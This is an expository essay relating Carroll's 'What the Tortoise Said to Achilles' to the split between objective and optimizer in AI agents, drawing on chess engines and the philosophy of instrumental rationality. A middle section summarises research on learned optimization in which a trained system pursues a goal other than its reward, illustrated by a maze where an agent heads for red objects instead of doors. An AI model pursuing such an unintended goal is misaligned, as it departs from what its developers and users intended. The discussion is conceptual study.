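# Objective and optimizer in AI agents, and the practical version of Lewis Carroll's regress

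## Carroll's tortoise and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that acts to achieve a goal. Theorists commonly divide an agent into an objective, which scores outcomes or actions, and an optimizer, which uses the scores to choose what to do. Philosophers of action similarly distinguish a person's ends from the person's readiness to take the means to them. Both fields face the same puzzle, which is that adding to the objective, or to the ends, never seems to supply the part that acts on them.

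Chess programs make the division easy to see. Stockfish, a free program stronger than any human player, uses a neural network stored in a .nnue file. For any position, the network outputs one number, an estimate of how good the position is. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a separate procedure called alpha-beta search uses that number to find a move. The search looks ahead through moves and replies to some depth, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. It skips any line that can no longer affect the choice.

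The file can't play chess on its own. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, even getting the number out requires a program that can read the file, and not every file works with every version of the program. Programmers can also replace the scoring file or the search separately. In June 2026, Francesco Torsello, posting as NathanDrake in *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, described a chess engine that reads one of Stockfish's network files but chooses its moves with his own search. Users can switch the engine to a second network, which lowers its rating by about 60 Elo points (enough for the stronger version to score roughly 59% against the weaker).

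The case is a little less clean than it looks, because the number in the file is a proxy for winning the game and a lot of past search has gone into it. The developers trained the first of these networks on evaluations of millions of positions, which they produced with a search of moderate depth. By Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the training set had grown to hundreds of billions of positions. Something outside the file still has to use the numbers, though it could be very small. A few lines of code that list the legal moves, score the position after each and play the highest-scoring move would be a planner, though a poor one.

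A good planner needs skill in leaving out most of the possible positions, and that skill belongs to the search. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, looking ten single moves ahead by brute force would mean searching 30^10 positions, or about 590 trillion. At that speed, choosing one move would take nearly two weeks.

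### The dialogue of 1895

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found a gap of this sort in logic. Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, was also a logician, and the piece is a three-page comic dialogue in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him a different kind of racecourse, a short stretch of reasoning from Euclid, and Achilles enters it in his notebook:

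- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. They also agree that a reader might accept A and B but not the hypothetical statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as such a reader and use logic to force it to accept Z.

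Achilles does the natural thing and asks the Tortoise to grant the missing hypothetical:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants it gladly, as soon as Achilles has written it down. Now, says Achilles, you must accept Z, because if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. But that is another hypothetical, the Tortoise points out, and one could accept A, B and C without having accepted it. Achilles asks for this one too:

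- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D and asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies that Logic would force it to. The Tortoise answers that whatever Logic tells them is worth writing down, and has Achilles add this as E. The narrator leaves and returns months later to find Achilles still writing. By the Tortoise's count, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

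The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but never infers the conclusion, Z. The step it doesn't take is modus ponens, which infers Q from P and "if P then Q". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) puts it, the widely agreed part of the lesson is that the Tortoise refuses to apply modus ponens to the premises it accepts, so accepting modus ponens as another premise will not get it to Z.

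Philosophers agree on much less beyond that. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, sorts their readings into four groups. The most common reading attributes the problem to a confusion between premises and rules of inference. Carroll came close to this when he told the editor of *Mind* that the truth of the "if" part, the truth of the "then" part and the validity of the step between them are three separate matters. Other readers think that the Tortoise has not understood the word "if". Gilbert Ryle's version of this view was that knowing a rule means knowing how to do something, and that no list of known truths amounts to such knowledge. W. V. Quine used the story to argue against the idea that logic rests on convention, since getting from a general convention to any particular inference already requires an inference.

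The remaining reading interests Engel most and carries over best to agents. On this reading, the Tortoise understands every word and agrees that the argument is valid, but still does not believe Z. Engel separates the questions of whether A and B imply Z, whether someone with good reasons for A and B would be reasonable to believe Z, and what actually moves a mind to believe it. One can answer the first two in full without addressing the third. Similarly, a machine may have a definite objective, and there may be a fact about which action is best by that objective, while nothing in the machine produces that action.

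### The same regress with means and ends

The practical version of Carroll's regress adds ends instead of premises. Philosophers use "instrumental rationality" for taking suitable means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, but does not intend the means, because they do not apply instrumental rationality to any of their ends. Suppose we recommend one more end, doing what instrumental rationality requires, and the person sincerely adopts it. They will ignore the means to that end too.

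An example from John Broome, given in the same encyclopedia entry for another purpose, shows how odd such a person would be. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only way out is through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames reach him. He has made no mistake of fact. If he also had the end of taking the means to his ends, going through the window would serve that end too, but he would still stay on the windowsill.

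Engel discusses a milder version that Simon Blackburn set in a restaurant, in an essay for the centenary of Carroll's piece. The Tortoise prefers lettuce to souvlaki and must now choose. It agrees that this preference is right, or good, or rational, and accepts any number of similar statements, but still doesn't choose the lettuce. Blackburn concludes that deliberation can end in a decision only if something outside the control of fact and reason comes in as a "brute extra". His Tortoise accepts a growing list of value judgments, rather than of ends as in the encyclopedia's version, but the result is the same.

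The argument applies only to someone who takes no means to any end. Ordinary people sometimes fail to take the means to an end because they are distracted or grieving, and a resolution to do better may well help them, because they do act on some of their resolutions. Philosophers also disagree about what the regress implies for reasons and rationality. Peter Railton and James Dreier think it gives instrumental rationality a special standing, while John Brunero draws a more modest lesson.

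### Objective, optimizer, policy and reward

In an AI agent, the objective is whatever scores outcomes or actions. It may be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or a goal stated in words. The optimizer, or planner, is whatever turns the objective into actions, whether by search, learned habit or otherwise. The result is a policy, a full rule for what the agent does in each situation it could meet. Stockfish's network file, its search and the time on the clock together determine its move in a given position. Its policy is not written down anywhere, and changing any of those three things changes it.

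In the usual notation, an agent that maximizes a utility function U picks the action

a* = argmax over a of E[U | a],

that is, the action with the highest expected utility. U could in principle be a very long table of numbers. "Argmax" is an operation: compare the actions and take the best. One might try to put the operation into the table by defining U′ = U + kM, where M is 1 for outcomes that the agent reached by effective means and 0 for the rest, and k is a bonus. But U′ is another table of numbers. It changes what happens only if something is already maximizing it, and then it mostly changes which actions win. This is the practical regress for machines, and as a point about tables and operations it is hard to dispute. Whether real systems divide so neatly into tables and operations is a good deal less clear.

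*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses "optimizer" in a stricter sense, only for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Under this definition, behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. The broader sense leaves open whether a trained system contains any search, which is often what researchers want to find out.

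Training brings in a second optimizer. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm produces the policy, rather than a programmer writing it by hand. The system acts, a reward function scores its behaviour, and the algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of current language models do this after initial training on huge collections of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main varieties, one that rewards the outputs people prefer and one that rewards correct results in tasks such as mathematics and programming. The training algorithm is an optimizer even in the strict sense, since it searches through possible settings of the network. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, with an objective of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer,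 from a Greek word for "below". Training may equally well produce a network that runs no search and only has a set of habits that happened to score well.

The trained system can therefore pursue something other than what the reward function rewards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary maze. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same rewards, so training does not favour either one. If the agents are placed after training in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first goes to the doors and the second to the red objects. The reward function has no more influence by then, because the network's outputs depend on what is inside the network.

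Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner imagines an AI that has been trained to pick up trash and knows that pressing a certain button would trigger another round of reinforcement. Turner argues that it would have no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash and never any thought of obtaining reinforcement. On this account, the reward shaped the policy without becoming its goal. A thought experiment cannot settle what any particular network has learned, and the essay goes on to ask when reward would be the target. But the example does show that it is unsafe to infer a system's goals from its reward function.

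The parallel with Achilles' notebook also weakens in training. Achilles could only add sentences, but a training algorithm changes the network itself, so it may build the ability to act on goals, which adding another goal would not supply. If it does, the reward function helped create a planner without containing one.

A language-model agent is a trained model that receives a goal as text and works inside a loop of ordinary software. The loop passes the model's outputs to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the task ends. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, call this software the harness and define the agent as the model and harness together. They treat the goal as something that conditions a particular run, not as an internal component of the agent. If a user adds "and pursue this effectively" to the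 goal, the extra text may well help, but only because the model already responds to instructions.

### Two kinds of coherence

Writers on agents use "coherence" for two quite different things, and the regress bears directly on only one of them.

Means-end coherence is a relation between intentions and beliefs. An agent violates it by intending an end, believing that it will achieve the end only if it intends a certain means, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that the means must be necessary and that the agent must believe it has to intend the means now. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and declines to fly may be planning to go by sea. A new doctoral student who does not yet intend to file the final paperwork is not incoherent if she trusts herself to file it when the time comes. Outright violations may be rarer than they first appear. An agent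 can repair one by intending the means, giving up the end or revising the belief.

Preference coherence is a matter of how an agent ranks its options, and it requires no intentions at all. The options are usually lotteries, meaning choices with uncertain results, such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. Expected utility theory sets four conditions on the ranking, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains in plain words:

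- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. This rules out preferences that run in a circle.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the probabilities do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

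An agent that meets all four conditions ranks lotteries as if by the expected value of some utility function. None of the conditions provides a way to find the best option, so the chess file's problem recurs on a larger scale. *Math for AI safety* considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing, as though an agent could maximize over an exponentially large space of possible futures.

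Either kind of coherence can occur without the other. Broome's man on the windowsill ranks living above dying, and his other preferences may satisfy every axiom, but he still does not go through the window. A traveller who prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Lisbon has circular preferences, but she is fully means-end coherent if she books the flight and packs a bag as soon as she settles on a destination.

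People overlook the difference partly because economists often infer preferences from choices. By that method, the man in the hotel simply prefers singing to escaping, and there is no failure to explain. To show that he is means-end incoherent, we need evidence of his end apart from what he does.

Most arguments about the goals of advanced AI concern preference coherence, or why one should expect a capable system to behave like a maximizer of expected utility. The practical regress does not answer that question, and a good answer to it would not show that a system plans. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the utilities attach to whole histories of action. Such a description therefore tells us very little about what a system will do next. It fits an agent that does nothing, as *Beyond Preferences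 in AI Alignment* (2024) notes. It also fits the bottle cap, to which Hubinger and colleagues give the objective "1 if the actions taken are those it in fact takes, 0 otherwise", on which it performs perfectly.

Coherence could be one more goal that an agent might acquire, weigh against others and perhaps give up. Constitutivists hold that it is a condition of having goals, so a system that never took steps toward anything would have no goals to neglect. It could also be a feature of architecture, meaning how a system works inside, including whatever training put there. Two systems with the same objective could then differ in how coherently they pursue it. Or coherence may be a pattern that observers find in behaviour, often useful for prediction and compatible with very different internal workings.

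## The view that pursuit must be built in

On one view, taking means to ends is something an agent does and can never be something it wants. Coherence would then be part of the agent's architecture. The main argument for this view is the practical regress, but the version in writing about AI and the version in philosophy establish different things.

### Beliefs that never reach the action system

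The best-known AI version comes from *Created Already In Motion* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He was explaining why no moral argument could persuade every possible mind. He begins with Carroll's dialogue and adds that we could offer a rock premises forever and it would never draw the conclusion, because a rock does not carry out modus ponens.

He then carries the point over to action with a made-up word, "fuzzle", which marks an action as the thing to do. (Readers disagreed about whether it meant "morally right" or just "chosen", but the argument works either way.) Suppose that a mind draws inferences perfectly well and believes two things:

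- (A) If a toddler is on the railway line, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle.
- (B) A toddler is on the railway line.

The mind concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but the toddler stays where it is because nothing yet connects such conclusions to the mind's muscles or motors. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add what he calls a dynamic, which sends X to the mind's action system whenever the mind comes to believe that X is fuzzle.

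Could another belief do the same job? Yudkowsky tries two:

- (C) If the mind believes that X is fuzzle, then sending X to the action system is fuzzle.
- (D) A mind that sends fuzzle plans to its action system is more fuzzle than a mind that does not.

C fails because it only lets the mind conclude that sending the rescue to the action system is fuzzle, and the mind does nothing with conclusions of the form "X is fuzzle". D would help only if the mind already had the dynamic of replacing its own code with code that it believes to be more fuzzle. D looks more promising than C because it is about what sort of mind to be, and a mind that believed it might start rebuilding itself, but rebuilding is an action too, so believing D isn't enough to cause it.

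That exception matters because it shows that full means-end reasoning need not come first. A program could start with only the habit of rewriting itself to match its beliefs about better programs and, given D, come to act on all its other conclusions. The system only needs to start with some process that turns what it contains into changes in what it does. Yudkowsky's requirement that a mind be "created already in motion" does not specify which process that must be.

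The word "dynamic" confused readers, so Yudkowsky added a note explaining that a dynamic is something that happens inside a system, as opposed to data that the system stores and works on. A rule written on paper does nothing by itself. A commenter who signed as Ari still thought the Tortoise could ask for more, and suggested that the mind might also need a Dynamic 2 to run the original dynamic when the right belief turns up, then a Dynamic 3 to run Dynamic 2. The reply in the thread was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things."

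This is a good reply, because a premise does nothing until someone draws a conclusion from it, but a process that is already running does not need another process to apply it. Physics can explain why a ball rolls downhill, but the ball does not have to look up a rule to roll. *Reasoning without regress* reaches a similar view of human inference. It examines proposals on which a person who infers something must also believe, or in some other way take it, that the premises support the conclusion. It finds none of them satisfactory and concludes that there is a strong case for allowing inference to be "blind". Simchen, in *Rules and Self-Citation*, prefers to think of rules as representations of behaviour, which people use for various purposes. On this view, the written rule in Yudkowsky's example would describe what a working mind does, and the mind would not need to consult it.

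Ari still ended up close to Yudkowsky, concluding that rules of inference are the machines into which we feed the axioms. Ari also drew a comparison with computers. Only some computers can run any program, and programming can't give the others that ability. For example, no sequence of key presses will turn a pocket calculator into a word processor.

### A robot at a junction

The same thing happens with numbers. A robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it gets 3 points immediately and the run ends. If it turns right, it gets nothing for the turn and 10 points at the next step.

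Three robots face these scores. A two-step planner adds up the points for each plan, compares 10 with 3 and turns right. A greedy planner looks only one step ahead, compares 0 with 3 and turns left. A robot with a fixed habit turns left without comparing anything.

An engineer wants all the robots to plan well and tries to achieve this by changing the scores. At the end of the run, a robot now gets 5 extra points if it picked the plan with the highest total, not counting the bonus. Turning right is now worth 15 points, while turning left is still worth 3 because it was not the best plan.

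| Robot | What it compares after the change | Turn before | Turn after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step planner | 15 for right, 3 for left | Right | Right |
| Greedy planner | 0 for right, 3 for left | Left | Left |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | Left | Left |

The greedy planner ignores the bonus because the 5 points arrive together with the 10, one step beyond where it looks. The habit doesn't use points. Only the two-step planner takes the bonus into account, and it was already turning right. Raising the bonus, even to five million points, wouldn't change what any of them does.

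The timing of the reward matters, however. If the engineer gave the 5 points as soon as the robot turned right, the greedy planner would compare 5 with 3 and turn right, since an immediate reward encodes the correct action in a form that even a short-sighted planner can use. The robot with the habit would still turn left.

A learning algorithm could change the habit. Suppose it runs the robot thousands of times, sometimes makes it turn right at random, and strengthens whichever turn brought more points over the whole run. The robot will learn to turn right. The engineer's bonus for good planning is unnecessary here too, because the algorithm compares the scores, and the original 10 and 3 are enough for it to favor the right turn.

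### What philosophers have drawn from the regress

The robot example shows that having scores does not by itself make an agent act on them. Philosophers have tried to draw much stronger conclusions from the practical regress, and they disagree about how much it supports.

Railton (1997), in *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, looked for requirements on action that hold whatever a person happens to want. Belief seems to have such requirements, since on the usual view two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons to believe something, even if their goals differ. Railton used the regress to answer a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his answer, the sceptic already shows a commitment to instrumental rationality by asking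 whether being rational would serve her ends. She cannot treat that commitment as one more end, to drop when she likes, because such an end would leave her in the Tortoise's position.

James Dreier went further. His 1997 essay discussed a means/ends rule: roughly, if you desire something and believe that an action will bring it about, you ought to do the action (quoted in Jollimore 2005, *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*). In 2001 he argued that we could not give reasons to a person who refused to make this kind of step, just as we cannot give the Tortoise reasons to believe Z. He concluded that accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being open to reasons at all, and that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". That seems to make everyone's reasons depend on their desires, and people who do not desire what morality requires might then have no reason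 to do it.

Neither philosopher requires the agent to hold a theory of rationality. Using an imagined agent called Ann, Jollimore explains that she has to be motivated to act as the principle requires but does not have to acknowledge it. Being motivated in this way is close to what Yudkowsky means by a dynamic.

Brunero (2005) rejects both accounts and replaces them with a smaller claim. He argues that instrumental rationality is a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. That commitment cannot be part of either of the things it combines. Similarly, a recipe's instruction to mix the flour and the eggs is not another ingredient, and adding more eggs does not mix them. Brunero says that his view does not support the idea that all practical rationality is instrumental.

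Brunero's conclusion is the easiest of the three to defend. *What's Special about Humeanism* (Hubin, 1999) separates two claims that are often made together, and the distinction shows the problem with Dreier's conclusion. The first claim is that reasons pass from ends to means, so that a person with a reason to climb the world's tallest mountain has a reason to climb Everest. The second is that reasons ultimately come from desires. Neither implies the other. Someone could hold that our reasons come from everyone's happiness, whether or not we care about it, and still think that they pass from ends to means. The regress bears only on the first claim. A person who never takes means to her ends will fail to act on moral and selfish ends alike, so her failure doesn't show which ends she has reason to pursue.

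According to the encyclopedia, Jollimore objects by drawing a parallel with belief. If Dreier were right, we should expect people to have reason to believe only what they are disposed to infer. But the available evidence may be enough by itself to give someone a reason. A doctor with test results on her desk that together point to a disease has reason to suspect it, even if she never connects them.

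Ralph Wedgwood offers Railton's sceptic a reply. She can think of means-end reasoning as a capacity that she exercises on her ends, which keeps her out of the regress and still lets her ask why she should exercise it. Having a capacity, such as the capacity to hold grudges, does not settle whether to use it.

The encyclopedia entry is not quite neutral here, because Brunero co-wrote it, but Hubin's distinction does not depend on the entry and is enough to block Dreier's conclusion. Wieland (2013), in *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves*, later returned to Brunero's question, rejected two existing suggestions about what arguments of this kind prove, and defended another.

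### Reasons and causes

Railton and Dreier ask what makes it rational to take the means to one's ends, which is a question about justification, while Yudkowsky's dynamics and the robot at the junction concern what causes a system to act. Carroll's story can illustrate both questions, so they are easy to confuse.

A philosophical retelling of the dialogue, set on a street corner, helps to distinguish them. Old Mrs. Ganderhoot has been standing in the rain for some time, and the narrator accepts all the facts in favour of helping her across the road. She then asks the narrator to agree that the narrator morally ought to help, that morality requires it, and finally that helping is the thing to do, all things considered. The narrator cheerfully agrees each time, then runs across the road alone.

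The "ought" gives no listener a further reason to help, because it means only that the rain, her age and the traffic amount to a good reason. If it counted as a further reason, we would have to add it to the list, draw a new "ought" from the longer list, add that one too, and so on without end. Hearing the "ought" could still easily have caused the listener to help, since plenty of people do act when told that they ought to, but this effect depends on the listener.

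The argument therefore loses much of what Railton and Dreier wanted from it when it is applied to machines. A robot that turns left out of habit is not irrational, and its behaviour raises no sceptical question that needs an answer. The causal argument also doesn't establish whether a system is any good, since the habit of turning left is a dynamic too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post correctly objected that having to start somewhere does not mean starting in the right place.

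Some epistemologists also treat Carroll's problem as one about justification. *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (2015) connects it with the conditions a person must meet for an inference to give her a justified belief, and with the danger that those conditions will multiply endlessly. A chess program doesn't have to meet any of these conditions to move a bishop.

The remaining claim is a causal one, that adding an item to the data a process works on does not supply the process. This needs qualifying, because data and process are not always separate in a computer. A program sits in memory as data until the processor runs it. If a computer runs every file it receives, we can give it a planner by sending it a planning program. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that there is no clear-cut line between telling a mind something and physically setting it in motion. Weak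 signals can give a programmable mind new dynamics, and even a rock can acquire them if someone first builds a machine out of it.

So some information added to a system could make it plan. The defensible claim is narrower: an addition to the objective leads to planning only through a process already at work, either inside the system or on it from outside, as a training algorithm is. That is enough to show that the engineer's bonus fails, because the greedy robot only reads two scores and takes the larger, rather than running its scores as a program.

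An optimizer also needs an objective. Jollimore remarks in a note on belief that purely formal methods, such as deduction, need something to work on. Similarly, a two-step planner with no points to add up could not choose an action, just as a table of points could not choose one without a planner.

Some philosophical accounts of means-end coherence carry over to machines better than Railton's or Dreier's. In a 2020 book, Brunero explains what goes wrong in an incoherent agent without relying on a reason to be coherent. Lee (2025) classes this view as "non-normative disjunctivism". In any case of means-end incoherence, either the agent's belief about the means is false or the agent will not achieve the end. Likewise, if a delivery robot never sets out on the only route its map shows, either the map is wrong or the parcel will not arrive.

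Joseph Raz's account also fits machines fairly well. According to the encyclopedia, Raz regards incoherence as a sign that an agent is not functioning properly, much as a misjudged distance may be a sign of poor eyesight. He does not infer that the agent always has a reason to be coherent. An engineer can say what proper functioning means for a robot she designed to deliver parcels, but it is harder to say for a network whose training produced tendencies nobody chose.

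### What "architecture" could mean

Suppose we accept the causal argument and say that coherence is a fact about an agent's architecture. This could mean that the agent contains a search component, that the agent as a whole has a certain disposition, or that its outputs show a certain pattern. The regress supports only the claim about a disposition.

The regress does not require a search component, meaning an identifiable part that generates possible plans, scores them and selects the best, as Stockfish's search does. Suppose the points at the junction vary, so that turning left earns a whole number of points from 0 to 10, and so does the second step after turning right. An engineer writes a table listing the better turn for each of the 121 combinations (left if they tie), and the robot reads the current points and looks up its turn. The robot turns right whenever right earns more, and it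 adjusts to changes in the points. It satisfies the regress because it acts on the scores, even though it never generates or compares two plans.

Even if the engineer had to compare the plans to write the table, that search is not part of how the robot works. A more serious objection is that such tables become impossibly large for any realistic task. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to search, or to do something that works as well, but it concerns storage and computing power and does not depend on Carroll's regress.

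If coherence is a pattern in outputs, it is whatever order an observer can find in an agent's behaviour. Revealed preference theory is an extreme version of this idea, since it holds that preferring something just is choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares the result to the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed and so commands only what will happen anyway, such as a sunset at the time given in his almanac.

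The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that if utility merely summarizes choices, people can hardly fail to maximize it except by being inconsistent. Hubin thinks they cannot fail even then. He imagines a man called Arnold at a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold goes from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, and then back to the Jacuzzi. He is now three dollars poorer and back where he started, exactly like someone whose circular preferences have led him to pay for a series of pointless swaps. But Arnold wanted some time in each room, and there is nothing wrong with his preferences. We cannot distinguish the two cases from behaviour alone.

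The regress requires an agent that has an end and does not act on it. If an agent's ends are whatever its behaviour reveals, there can be no such agent, and the regress cannot begin. By the standard of revealed preference, the greedy robot prefers 3 points now to 10 points later. This does not refute the pattern view, which may still be useful for prediction, but its supporters need an argument other than the regress.

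A pattern of behavior can also be too limited to distinguish robots that would act differently if the points changed. At the original junction, a robot with a fixed habit of turning right behaves exactly as the two-step planner does. If we cut the reward after the right turn from 10 points to 2, the planner switches to the left, but the robot with the habit still turns right.

That difference is one of disposition: the agent tends to take means to its ends across a range of ends and circumstances, whatever mechanism is responsible. The regress does support the claim that a coherent agent must have this disposition. Any mechanism that reliably got the Tortoise from premises to conclusion would solve its problem. This also fits Yudkowsky's definition of a dynamic as a property of how a physical system develops over time. We do need some way to identify the agent's ends apart from its choices,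 or we are only describing revealed preference. For the robots, the points identify those ends.

Constitutivists such as Christine Korsgaard make the stronger claim that having an end at all includes a commitment to the means. The regress does not depend on this claim, because it would also arise for an agent that really had ends but was never moved by them.

The disposition need not be perfect, either. Hubin argued in a 1999 paper that part of what it means to value something is to be typically moved to act by it, though a person may sometimes be unmoved by what she values. Inference is similarly patchy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled knowing that "aqua" is Latin for water but not noticing it in "aqueduct", because seeing a word did not prompt a search for its root. The commenter suspected that people often miss conclusions because they never have the relevant facts in mind at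 the same time.

An agent may likewise act on some of its ends and neglect others, or manage short plans and fail at long ones. The greedy robot plans only one step ahead. When it can have 3 points or none at the next step, it always takes the 3. It would turn right at the original junction if the engineer let it look two steps ahead, without changing the points.

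## The views that pursuit comes with a goal or can be wanted

The robot with the fixed habit was scored the same way as the two-step planner, but nothing inside it read the score. Constitutivists would deny that this robot had a goal, though it seems natural to say that it had one and failed to pursue it. They hold that a score nothing pursues is no one's goal, and that anything with a goal takes means to it at least some of the time. Other writers hold that an agent can want to pursue its goals rationally, and can come to do so because it wants to. If either group is right, means-end reasoning is less separate from goals than the practical regress makes it seem.

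### Willing an end

Immanuel Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it, so far as reason decides what he does. He called the claim analytic, meaning it follows from what willing an end is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is puzzling. If the claim were true by definition, nobody could will an end and neglect the means, so Broome's man on the windowsill would not really intend to live. Some philosophers, including Stephen Finlay, accept that nobody can be incoherent in this way. But Kant also stated the rule as a command, and he thought commands make sense only for someone who can disobey them.

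Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), defends a Kantian account that avoids this problem. On her account, "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end", which includes a commitment to taking the means. People can break this commitment, just as they can break a promise they have made. The man in the hotel has therefore committed himself to the window, and he fails by his own standard when he stays where he is. Merely wanting something carries no such commitment. A person can coherently want an expensive car and decline to take the kind of job that would pay for it.

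On this account, willing an end already commits a person to taking the means to it, so nobody needs a further end of taking the means to their ends. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that we are required to take the means to our ends only if other principles direct us to adopt certain ends, so means-end rationality is not the whole of practical reason. That is nearly the reverse of Dreier's conclusion that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

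### The regress as an argument against realism

In a 2009 book, Korsgaard used the regress to attack realism, the view that there are facts about what we ought to do that hold independently of how we reason or what we will. Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, goes through her argument in detail. The realist holds that we have reason to take the means to our ends, and that this is simply a fact. Someone asks why she should apply that fact when she acts. The realist might reply:

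- Everyone has the end of taking the means to their ends.
- We have reason to do what promotes our ends.
- Taking the means to our ends promotes that end.
- So we have reason to take the means to our ends.

Even if everyone has this end, the second line is the very fact she was asking about. The realist could start instead from the end of doing good actions, or of doing what reasons support, but would still need the second line. Tanyi points out that this is strictly a circle, not an infinite regress, though the effect is much the same because the same question keeps arising. Korsgaard argues that the means-end principle cannot be a piece of knowledge that we apply in action, since it is the principle by which we apply things.

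The encyclopedia gives a reasonable realist answer. For a fact to be normative is for it to require some action, so a person who accepts the fact and asks why she should act on it has not understood it. This may settle the question of authority, but it doesn't answer the causal question about machines, because the man on the windowsill could understand perfectly well that the facts require him to move and still not move.

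Korsgaard also requires more of an agent than an engineer would. An engineer would be happy with an agent conditioned always to take the means to its ends. Tanyi explains that this would not satisfy Korsgaard, who requires the agent to act because it recognizes that it has reason to. The thesis that bears on AI systems is the weaker one that a state counts as a goal only if it tends to lead the agent to take the means to it. One can accept this thesis and leave open whether machines recognize reasons.

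### Ends that people do not endorse

Korsgaard holds that to will an end, a person must see it as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) objects that people often pursue ends they do not endorse. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia. In one of Wallace's examples, a teacher who wants to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term may go without accepting that its pleasures are any reason to skip class. He thinks an angry or embittered person may even choose an action because it seems bad.

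People can be very good at pursuing ends they don't endorse. Wallace mentions many people's extraordinary talent for procrastinating, and calls this sort of skill cleverness. The teacher who skips class might look up the trains, pack a towel and leave early enough to get a good spot. If commitment to the means came from endorsing the end, the teacher should lack that commitment, yet forgetting the towel would be the same kind of mistake as on a day off.

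Korsgaard replies that a person must be able to fail to carry out a choice, or we could not distinguish what she does from what her impulses cause. Korsgaard thinks this is possible only if the person commits to a general principle about reasons. Wallace agrees that failure must be possible but thinks an ordinary plan is enough. The teacher can fail to carry out the plan "I shall go to the beach in order to swim", whether or not swimming is worth the trouble.

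Wallace's own explanation of means-end coherence, as the encyclopedia presents it, relies on beliefs. Intending an end involves believing that it is possible. Suppose a woman intends to catch a ferry, believes that she cannot catch it unless she intends to leave now, and knows that she does not intend to leave now. Her beliefs then imply that she cannot catch the ferry, which contradicts the belief that came with her intention. The contradiction does not depend on her approving of the trip. But she may not notice that she has formed no intention to leave, and he has to say that overlooking this is irrational.

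The constitutive view is easier to apply to machines because it does not require an agent to think its goal is worthwhile, a condition that machines might not meet. If a delivery robot's map shows only one bridge to the destination and its schedule includes no crossing, a consistency check could report that the parcel will not arrive, but some other process would still have to respond to the report.

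### How often an agent must follow through

Korsgaard's second argument does not depend on endorsement. She argues that if I always let timidity, idleness or depression stop me, I never really will an end. Different desires then move me in turn, and there is no agent over and above them. So I must conform to the means-end principle in order to be an agent at all.

Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver both object to the step from "always" to every case. A person who usually follows through can neglect the means to one end without ceasing to be an agent. The argument gives her a reason to conform only when she has failed so often that her agency is at risk. The encyclopedia notes more generally that a reason to have a disposition is not automatically a reason to exercise it on each occasion, which supports their objection.

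This objection seems right, so the constitutive view needs a threshold: having a goal requires some following through, but not full coherence. Nobody has said exactly where the threshold lies, and counting successes may not be enough to find it. Suppose an AI assistant must remove clashes from a calendar, and a hundred come up in a month. If it removes 97, it has the goal in any ordinary sense. If it removes two, about as many as random edits would, it probably doesn't. If it removes fifty, the answer depends on which ones. An assistant that fixes every simple clash but fails whenever it would have to move a third meeting seems to have the goal and lack a skill. One that ignores half of the clashes for no discernible reason is a harder case.

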